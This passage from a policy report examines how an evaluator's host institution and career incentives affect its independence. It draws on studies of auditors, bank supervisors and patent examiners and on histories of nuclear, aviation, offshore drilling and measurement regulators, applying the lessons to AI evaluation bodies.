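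The evidence for capture was weaker. State departments charge banks fees that rise with the bank's size, while the two federal agencies charge nothing for examinations. State supervisors were especially lenient toward large banks, which could be because their departments depended on the fees. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so the other two explanations fit equally well. General measures of corruption in a state did not predict lenient ratings. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues listed capture by industry among the possible explanations in their 2012 draft, but reported no support for corruption in the 2013 version.

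A stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate, but states with more lenient supervisors did have more bank failures. Banks were also more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal supervisors had rated them much more harshly than state supervisors had. Federal supervision did not measurably slow the growth of lending, so there was little sign that it was too harsh. These comparisons are correlations, without the protection against confounding that the rotation between supervisors provides. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is accordingly more cautious than the 2013 manuscript, and concludes only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

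The rotation shows that an evaluator's employer can change the result even when the rules are identical. State and federal agencies differ in training, funding and priorities, so the rotation alone cannot identify which feature of the employer is responsible. It also covers mostly small banks that had recently received one of the two best ratings, and supervisors might disagree more or less about a large bank in crisis.

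### When evaluators leave for industry

An evaluator's next employer may matter as well as the present one. In Laffont and Tirole's model of hidden findings, one way a company can reward silence is with the hope of a later job. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looked for this effect among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid work, nearly always at law firms that file patent applications for inventors.

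One study linked about a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one and the firm that filed it. Examiners granted patents more often to firms that later hired them, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, compared with an average grant rate of 63 per cent. The smaller estimate adjusts for how often each examiner granted patents overall and how often each firm obtained them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not simply pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.

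An examiner might have joined a firm because its applications were good, in which case the favourable decisions would be innocent. Several other results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about five percentage points. They may have been keeping several possible employers happy.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
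- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.
- Patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less valuable.

Tabakovic and Wollmann did not conclude that governments should ban such moves. A ban could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. Their figures are also not evidence of explicit deals, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same results.

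Other studies have linked the prospect of an industry job to greater strictness. In the banking study, states whose examiners more often moved into finance had stricter supervisors, the opposite of what capture would predict. The researchers thought this was because these states had better examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite deHaan and colleagues (2015), who found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, hired the commission's harsher prosecutors. Tabakovic and Wollmann report mixed results for credit rating analysts. Analysts gave slightly better ratings to companies they later joined, but in one study by Kempf (2015) those same analysts were more accurate overall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concluded that the effect varies between agencies.

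These results may differ because employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies in court wants a lawyer who can build a strong case, and a record of tough prosecutions demonstrates that skill. A patent firm that deals with the same examiner many times can benefit directly from the examiner's goodwill. An AI company might want both skill and goodwill. Finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed would help an evaluator who hoped to join a developer's safety team, but publishing it in a way that embarrassed the developer might not. Evaluators hoping for industry jobs could therefore test thoroughly but report mildly. A host could reduce the risk of mild reporting by letting someone else, who was not hoping for an industry job, decide what to publish.

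### Formal and actual independence

While the studies above compare decisions, political scientists have compared whole agencies to see whether those with stronger legal protection are freer from politicians in practice. They usually start with the index of formal independence from Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), which covers regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. A researcher scores each agency's founding law on questions such as how long the head's term is, whether ministers can dismiss the head, and who controls the budget.

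Combining the answers is difficult, because nobody knows how many points a six-year term is worth compared with a separate budget. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, therefore used data from 175 agencies to estimate how closely each answer was related to an underlying level of independence. A high weight means that the answer separates agencies with strong legal protection from those with weak protection. Their later work on western Europe used 22 questions, including these:

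| Question about the agency's legal position | Weight |
|---|---|
| May the head hold another public office? | 1.52 |
| Does the head serve a fixed term? | 1.16 |
| Does the law state that the agency is independent? | 1.09 |
| Can the head be dismissed? | 0.58 |
| Who controls the budget? | 0.16 |
| Where does the funding come from? | 0.13 |
| Who is in charge of personnel policy? | 0.13 |

Money and personnel, two of the main channels through which a host can influence an evaluator, have the lowest weights. The weights are low because an agency's rules on budgets and staff are only weakly related to the rest of its legal protection, so they don't measure how much money and personnel matter in practice. An AI evaluation body could therefore score highly even if its host controls its money, which is the weakness Barkow described.

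Actual independence is harder to score, since politicians rarely record their interference. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the careers of 321 agency heads at 87 regulators. They calculated how often the head changed, and how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government. After putting both figures on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, they defined

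actual independence = 1 − (*T* + *V*) / 2,

where *T* is the turnover of heads and *V* is their vulnerability to a change of government. An average agency scores 1, and one whose heads leave often, especially after elections, scores less. At the Greek financial markets regulator, for example, one of five changes of government led to a new head, so its vulnerability before rescaling was 0.2. On that occasion the new government replaced the entire board.

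Hanretty and Koop found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence, but that respect for the rule of law and the number of political actors who had to agree to a decision also mattered. Earlier results were mixed. Maggetti (2007) measured actual independence by the share of agency heads who left before completing two thirds of their term. He found that it was explained by an agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of political actors who had to agree to a decision, but not by its formal independence. The two studies' scores for actual independence are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.67, although the studies reached different conclusions about the role of the law. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a review of the field, concluded that laws shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

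A measure of independence based on departures can also give the wrong result. Portugal's government decided not to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of the competition authority, after he argued with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. He had apparently acted with great independence, but his departure lowers the authority's score. Conversely, a head who never upsets a minister may stay for many years and raise the score. Hanretty and Koop found little sign of subservience among the 26 heads who had served 12 years or more, so this second error is probably uncommon in their data.

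The indices measure independence from politicians, not from industry. Maggetti argued that more of one may mean less of the other, because "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters". On this view, an AI institute under close ministerial control might be harder for developers to influence. The indices also cover only regulators outside the ministerial hierarchy, whereas most AI evaluation bodies are inside it. However, Egeberg and Trondal (2009), cited by Hanretty and Koop, found that officials in Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than officials in ministries did. This is modest evidence that moving an evaluator out of a ministry would change its behaviour, though agencies and ministries also do different work, which could explain some of the difference.

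### How far the findings apply to AI

Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so these studies are hard to repeat. Suppose evaluators in one kind of host reported a serious flaw in 60 per cent of models, and equally skilled evaluators in another kind reported one in 40 per cent. Researchers would need about 95 independent models for each host to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing the same models in both hosts would reduce this number, but models from the same developer are not fully independent of each other. Even a large effect of the host could therefore go undetected for years.

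The small number of AI developers also changes evaluators' incentives. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory as a client could look for another, but an AI evaluator who loses access to one leading developer may be unable to examine a large part of the field. Duflo and colleagues noted that a market with few auditors can encourage honesty, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. But they added that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States had not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

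AI evaluation also often lacks an agreed standard. The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution against a legal limit, so the researchers could identify a false report by repeating the measurement. When an AI evaluator reports that a model gives little help to an attacker, there is often no agreed level of help to compare it with. A biased evaluator could skew its findings without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests, ending the search for ways around the model's safeguards sooner, or describing the same result in milder words. To detect this, a second team would have to repeat the evaluation on the same version of the model, with the same tools and time, and then run tests of its own. Governments could copy this part of the Gujarat reform most directly, because they would not have to move any institute to a new host.

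The most serious obstacle to applying the Gujarat results to public AI institutes is that testing is voluntary. The institutes do not depend on fees from the companies they test, so they already have the independent funding that the experiment introduced. But they do depend on developers for pre-deployment access. A developer that can choose which institutes see its unreleased models is in a similar position to a factory choosing its auditor, and an institute known for harsh public reports may receive fewer invitations. Moving an institute to a different host would not remove this pressure.

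The plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution because they expected punishment. Most AI evaluation bodies cannot require access or impose penalties. A more independent host might lead them to report more honestly, as the new rules did for the auditors, without making the models safer.

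## What happened when safety bodies were separated from agencies that promote an industry

Histories of safety bodies that were separated from agencies promoting an industry show what happens when a whole agency moves to a new host institution. These histories lack the controls used in the studies of auditors and bank supervisors.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made nuclear weapons, to both encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards. Utilities hesitated because reactors were expensive and unproven, and members of Congress threatened to make the AEC build its own plants if companies held back. AEC officials therefore worried about strict rules as well as accidents. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".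 *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concluded that the AEC considered promotion more urgent than safety, but not more important.

The two duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. It then voted three to one to approve construction, but required the utilities to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

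The oversight committee's staff considered splitting the AEC, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957, Congress instead put the expert panel into law, required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners government insurance. A government could likewise leave an AI evaluation body in its host but take away the host's power to withhold its findings.

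The AEC's regulatory staff imposed some requirements over the industry's protests, and in 1971 the agency proposed design targets that would in effect cut permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold. But it lost public trust in a series of disputes over reactor cooling, waste and environmental damage, and one critic compared its two roles to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Some politicians instead wanted a split so that nuclear plants could be licensed faster, and President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency to do this after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974, and its two successors opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over energy research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation.

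The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and development officials could no longer overrule its safety decisions. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory work and many unsettled safety questions. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

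The detailed findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island included several examples:

- A serving NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".
- The NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but an industry association's opposition delayed them. The lack of a full display of core temperatures later added to the operators' confusion.
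- The main inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading company records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

The commission's findings show that an evaluator can keep a promotional outlook for years after losing its promotional mandate, which fits Kwak's account of cultural capture. The commission did not measure whether the NRC was stricter than the AEC had been, so its findings leave open whether the split helped. Walker and Wellock thought that development goals were less likely to override the NRC's safety judgements than the AEC's, although both were NRC historians.

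The NRC changed a great deal after the accident without moving to a new host institution. It stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site, tightened its requirements for operator training, and opened an office to look for warning signs in plants' operating records. It issued no full-power licences until August 1980.

### Nuclear power in Japan

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency, NISA, was part of METI, the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. METI now also oversees the agency that houses Japan's AI institute. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a parliamentary inquiry found that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known a tsunami could disable the backup electricity supply.

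The ten-member Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reported that the commission blamed long-standing collusion for the disaster and thought it could have been avoided.

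The inquiry's findings are better evidence of capture than a list of officials who later worked for utilities, because the inquiry examined what the regulator knew and failed to do. They are weaker evidence that the host ministry caused the capture. METI's mandate to promote nuclear power gave NISA little reason to resist TEPCO, but TEPCO also knew its plants better than any outsider, and would have had that advantage over a regulator in any ministry.

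In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. Many of its first staff came from NISA, but a new rule restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter standards that every existing reactor had to meet before restarting, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2020, the owner of the Sendai plant had to shut down a reactor after missing the authority's deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024, the authority rejected a restart for the first time because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor at the Tsuruga plant.

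Utilities permanently closed many older reactors rather than pay to upgrade them, so some of the weakest candidates never reached a decision. One rejection in 12 years therefore doesn't necessarily show leniency. The Sendai shutdown is better evidence of independence, because the authority enforced its deadline against a plant that was already running.

METI has since regained some influence. In 2023, parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to a law that METI administers. The authority approved the accompanying inspection rules four to one, and the dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did not make reactors safer.

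Moving a regulator to a new host also does not ensure that it asks the right questions. In its ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) described "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and everyone treats a plant that completes them as safe. The alternative is for the regulator to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and require the operator to work out how to meet it. The American inquiry into Three Mile Island had criticised the NRC and the industry for the same habit of equating compliance with safety. An independent AI evaluator could make this mistake if it ran a fixed list of tests and treated a pass as proof that a model was safe.

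### Offshore drilling in the United States

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced safety and environmental rules on the rigs. Its safety inspectors therefore worked for an agency that brought in money when drilling went ahead, and that had handled more than $210 billion in revenue. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar called these roles "conflicting missions" in May 2010. A month earlier, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico had killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US waters.

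Investigators had already found serious problems at the MMS, including allegations of sex and drug use involving its employees and the industry. *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) distinguishes these personal conflicts of interest from the agency's conflict of missions and notes that the two might need different remedies. For example, an ethics code can forbid inspectors to accept gifts from oil companies, but it does not change an agency's reasons for wanting more drilling.

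The spill also reversed the direction of reform. A House bill introduced in September 2009 would have merged most of the MMS with another agency's oil and gas programme, because its sponsor thought it inefficient for one agency to lease land and another to collect the money. The version the House passed after the spill would have abolished the MMS and divided its work among three new bodies. Without waiting for Congress, Salazar began a similar division by administrative order. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later, the rest of the MMS became a leasing bureau and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), according to a BSEE fact sheet.

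All three stayed in the Interior Department, so the split moved the conflict up to the Secretary, who was responsible for both the revenue and the safety rules. Offshore energy brought in about $6.5 billion in public receipts in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*.

The new bureau was slow to improve. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) that the reorganisation was complete but that the department still had trouble putting new requirements into practice. BSEE began restructuring in October 2013, and GAO later found that it had not fully corrected weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. Its internal investigations unit, for example, had no electronic system for managing cases. According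 to Petroleum News, the Interior Department replied that creating BSEE had dealt with the conflicting responsibilities. Both GAO and the department could be right, because separation can remove a conflict of missions without giving inspectors the skills, procedures and equipment they need.

### An accident investigator without regulatory power

Of these bodies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is most like an AI institute. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft. When it opened in 1967, it was formally independent but relied on the Department of Transportation for money and administration. In 1974, Congress decided that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all others, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department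 regulated and ran parts of the transport system, so a thorough investigator might have to blame it. The NTSB left the department in April 1975.

Along with independence, the bill described in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) gave the board its own budget authorisation, rising from $14 million to $18 million over three years, and required technical qualifications for new members. It also required the Secretary of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 60 days. The same rule would suit AI institutes well, since they also depend on persuasion. A minister or developer could still reject a finding, but would have to explain why.

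The law also protects the board's five members. InterPilot (2017), a magazine for airline pilots, reports that a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and that no more than three may belong to the president's party. It adds that many investigations produce more recommendations to the regulator than to anyone else, so the NTSB does not seem to spare the department that once housed it.

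The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. It has issued over 15,500, so if recipients have acted on none of the open ones, the share of all recommendations is about 67 per cent. Even the lower figure is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but either is a poor measure of independence, because a board could raise its rate by recommending only changes that recipients already wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, critics raised this concern when the board began working more closely with transport agencies to draft its recommendations. The rate also covers years before the board left the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it does not show what difference leaving made.

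The NTSB remains dependent on industry for expertise. In 2005 it had only about 425 employees, and it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join the fact-finding stage of its investigations. NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005) says these parties may not take part in the analysis. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* found that this arrangement usually worked well but involved "inherent conflicts of interest". It also found that the board lacked training, equipment and facilities. The Congressional Research Service described companies lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the board to use more government laboratories and universities instead.

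An AI institute could adopt the same division by letting a developer's engineers explain how a model works but not help decide what the test results mean. The comparison is weaker for access, because the NTSB has a legal duty to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and does not need a company's consent.

### Aviation certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had duties both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation but left the agency in the same department.

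The FAA still relied on manufacturers when approving aircraft. The law allowed it to delegate checks to manufacturers' employees, who acted on its behalf while the manufacturers paid them. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor, and it made the software more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA did not know enough about the software to assess it independently. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

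After losing its mandate to promote aviation, the FAA still lacked engineers who knew the aircraft as well as Boeing's did. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it, but did not end delegation. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, critics again attacked the practice of leaving some safety inspections to manufacturers, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*.

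The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can rely too heavily on a company even when promoting the industry is no longer part of its job. It does not show that the 1996 reform was useless, since nobody knows how the FAA would have behaved if it had kept its duty to promote aviation. AI evaluators face a similar risk, because developers usually know far more than they do about how a model was trained and what it did in earlier tests. A new host would help with this only if it could pay for staff able to check the developer's account.

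### Recent pressure on independent commissions

Legal separation can also weaken over time. According to Wellock and Boyle, the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. Many of the NRC's critics think it is too cautious, and a regulator with no duty to promote a technology may give too little weight to its benefits. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This brought some concern for those benefits back into the regulator's work, without restoring the AEC's mandate to promote the industry.

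In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner to be removed in the NRC's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The law allows NRC commissioners to be removed only on the same grounds as NTSB members, and Hanson said he was given no cause. Another commissioner then resigned, leaving the NRC with three members, the minimum it legally needed to make decisions. The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025. Trump had dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a month before Hanson.

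These events weaken the case for relying on fixed terms alone to protect independence. If a president can remove commissioners despite the law, moving an AI evaluation body into an independent commission might protect it from a ministry that promotes the industry but not from the head of government. The loss of staff may matter as much as the dismissals, because an agency with too few experts has to rely more on the companies it oversees.

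### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

When governments move a safety body to a new host, they usually change other things at the same time. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, its safety standards and its rules on staff careers together, and the NTSB gained its own budget authorisation when it left the Department of Transportation. If a safety body is stricter after the move, any of these changes could be the reason.

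Disasters also change behaviour by themselves. The Three Mile Island accident led to more inspectors and stricter rules at the NRC while its host stayed the same, so some of the improvement after Fukushima or Deepwater Horizon would probably have happened without a split. The AEC's division is easier to interpret because no reactor disaster prompted it, and an inquiry found clear signs of the old outlook four years later.

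Serious accidents are too rare to show whether separation improves safety. Suppose an industry has one every 20 years on average, and accidents occur independently. If a government separates the regulator and safety does not improve, the chance of no serious accident in the next 20 years is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so 20 years without one would be weak evidence that the split had worked. An accident soon after a split could also result from decisions that the old agency made years earlier. The NRC, for example, inherited many plants that the AEC had already approved.

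The choice of cases creates another bias. Investigators look hardest at agencies that have failed, and they already know which warnings turned out to matter. Joint agencies that avoided disaster get less attention, so these histories cannot show how often a promotional host leads to lax safety work. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the findings of separated and joint agencies on similar plants, including agencies that never had a major accident.

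## National measurement institutes under pressure

Some evaluators have kept the same host for generations, and their records show how far a reputation for careful science can protect them without structural separation. The clearest examples are national metrology institutes, their countries' highest laboratories for measurement standards. The American institute, NIST, was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988 and has been part of the Department of Commerce for more than a century.

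### Why measurement institutes are trusted

A national measurement institute maintains the references for quantities such as length, mass and voltage, so that a factory and its customers can agree on a measurement. Most firms need accurate references more than favourable ones. The institutes also publish their methods and compare results with each other, which makes a biased measurement hard to hide.

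Scientists at national measurement institutes tend to stay for decades. The US National Bureau of Standards had only four directors in its first fifty years, and George Vinal, who had led its electrochemistry section since 1918, was still working on batteries there in 1948. The Bureau could not license or ban anything, and its fifth director, Allen Astin, described it to the Senate in 1953 as "a fact finding organization".

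These protections work less well when an institute tests a commercial product. Such tests were a tiny part of the Bureau's work. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official NIST history, testing for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of the budget. The Bureau normally avoided naming brands in its publications, because praise for one product would bring complaints from competitors, and criticism could ruin a small firm.

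An early dispute involved a waterproof paint called Aquella. Two magazines praised it in articles that misreported the Bureau's tests, and the director wrote a letter correcting them in December 1945. More than 20,000 people asked for information about the paint. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of would-be distributors, and the Secretary of Commerce retracted the director's letter. The Bureau sent out a summary of the experimental results instead. The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's host, had overruled the director on how to describe measurements that nobody disputed.

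### The AD-X2 battery additive

In the late 1940s a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he claimed would revive worn-out car batteries. It was mostly two common salts, sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate. The Bureau had been testing such additives since the early 1920s and had first condemned them in 1925, according to the historian Martin (2025). Ritchie replied that his product was different and took his case to Washington. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

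Astin, then acting director, hoped to end the argument with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. In May 1952, staff put AD-X2 into a randomly chosen half of a group of numbered batteries. Only Astin knew which half, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. A panel that was only guessing would have had a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly, so even this small test could have produced strong evidence for AD-X2 if the powder had had a visible effect.

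Ritchie rejected the result, saying the staff had not followed his procedure for when to replace acid with water. Astin thought that point was settled, but nobody had put it in writing.

In December 1952 the staff of a Senate committee released tests by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that seemed to contradict the Bureau's. A chemist advising the committee said they proved AD-X2 valuable. The committee's press release left out a comment by one of the MIT scientists, who could not say that the reported effects benefited drivers. The MIT team had also used very dilute acid, of a strength found only in nearly flat batteries. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of the eight reported effects, a change in the size of gas bubbles that made no difference to normal use. An AI evaluation can mislead in the same way if it gives a model different tools or less time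 than real users would.

### The removal and return of the director

The Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, stopped Ritchie's mail as fraudulent on 24 February 1953. The new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had promised a better climate for business, and he was a director of a company that had used Ritchie's battery additive, AD-X2, and liked it. Three days later, the Postmaster General suspended the fraud order at Weeks's request. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, then ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A department official told the Bureau to burn its pamphlet on them, but settled for locking the copies away. The head of the photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case it disappeared.

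On 24 March, Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. Astin had no legal protection because the director served at the president's pleasure, but no earlier director had been asked to resign at a change of government. A week later, Weeks told the Senate that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". The department also began requiring its approval for many of the Bureau's planned publications.

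Newspapers and scientific societies protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The threat had force because the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the Bureau's work. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* calculates that work for them made up 83 per cent of the Bureau's spending in the 1953 financial year. The head of the Bureau's weapons research warned that losing these staff would set back the country's guided missile programme.

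Weeks also needed help from the people he had offended, because he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine how the Bureau had handled AD-X2. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Bronk also belonged to the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that Congress had created to review the Bureau every year and report to the Secretary. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. On 21 August he announced that Astin would remain as director (Schooley, *Allen V. Astin*). Sheaffer lost his authority over the Bureau and soon resigned.

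The academy's committee on batteries reported on 30 October, more than two months after Astin's reinstatement, so its findings cannot explain his return. The committee called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and agreed that AD-X2 had no merit. Martin argues that the scientists won a political victory, and that the facts alone would not have been enough. They lost on the product itself. The Post Office permanently cancelled its fraud order on 20 August, citing conflicting scientific testimony, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against Ritchie in 1956.

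The Bureau had meanwhile put AD-X2 or a similar additive into three of six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated cells held 3.5 per cent as much charge as the untreated ones.

### Which protections worked in 1953

The random, blinded test did not save Astin's job. It persuaded scientists but few of the senators, who could not believe that so many experienced mechanics had been fooled. The Bureau's lack of regulatory power did not protect him either. Weeks pointed out that the Bureau's findings could lead other agencies to charge a firm with fraud or cut off its mail, so a small business might fear the Bureau as much as it would a regulator. AI evaluation bodies are in a similar position if customers or ministers act on their reports.

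Astin had powerful supporters whom Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce, did not control. The armed forces needed Astin's staff, and the academy could withhold a review that Weeks had publicly promised. The Visiting Committee gave outside scientists a formal way to intervene, but according to Martin, some members had thought of using the dispute to install a director they liked better, and defended Astin only when they saw what was at stake for science. Astin's calm manner also won over senators who still doubted his results.

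A threat of mass resignation would not give the same protection to a small AI evaluation body whose work no other department needs. The threat would be believable, though, because AI evaluators can easily find other jobs. The 1953 campaign also did not protect the heads of scientific units from dismissal, as the removal of the US centre's director in April 2026 showed.

The Bureau kept its freedom to reach adverse findings but lost some of its freedom to choose tests and publish the results. The committee that Weeks appointed to review its work, chaired by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary handle the political side of commercial product tests and the director the technical side. This protected the measurements from interference but gave the host more say over whether to test a product at all. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.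 As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on its battery publications.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG random number standard

Half a century later, NIST approved a method that probably contained a deliberate weakness. This time there was no public fight, and the pressure came from outside NIST's host department. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, both protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA when it writes encryption standards, so NIST was taking advice from an agency that could benefit from a weak standard.

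The method, Dual_EC_DRBG, produced the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. It used two fixed public values, called *P* and *Q*, to turn a hidden internal number into a stream of apparently random numbers. Anyone who chose both values could build in a secret mathematical relationship between them. They could then use that relationship and a short stretch of the output to work out the hidden number and predict all later output.

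The NSA supplied the method and the recommended values of *P* and *Q*. NIST learned in 2005, while an industry committee was still drafting its own version of the standard, that such a trapdoor was possible, but still published the method in 2006. NIST allowed users to generate their own values, but it recommended the NSA's and required products to include them to pass its validation programme.

In 2006 researchers also showed that the output was slightly biased, a basic fault in a random number generator. Discarding some of the output would have removed the bias and, as experts later realised, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said no change was needed, and NIST agreed.

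In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. It withdrew its support for the method in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). By then, more than 50 NIST-validated products or components included it.

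NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the committee that had defended Astin, for an outside review. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes separate assessments by the experts it consulted. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and found that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively" to the NSA. Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations. A NIST staff member told the reviewers that the agency had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

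Felten blamed a shortage of skill and time for part of the failure. When NIST drafted the standard, it had no expert on elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG, and its staff concentrated on the methods they understood better. In the AD-X2 affair, by contrast, the Bureau had three decades of experience with batteries and could show exactly why the MIT results were misleading. Making NIST more independent would not have given it an expert on elliptic curves, but a larger budget might have.

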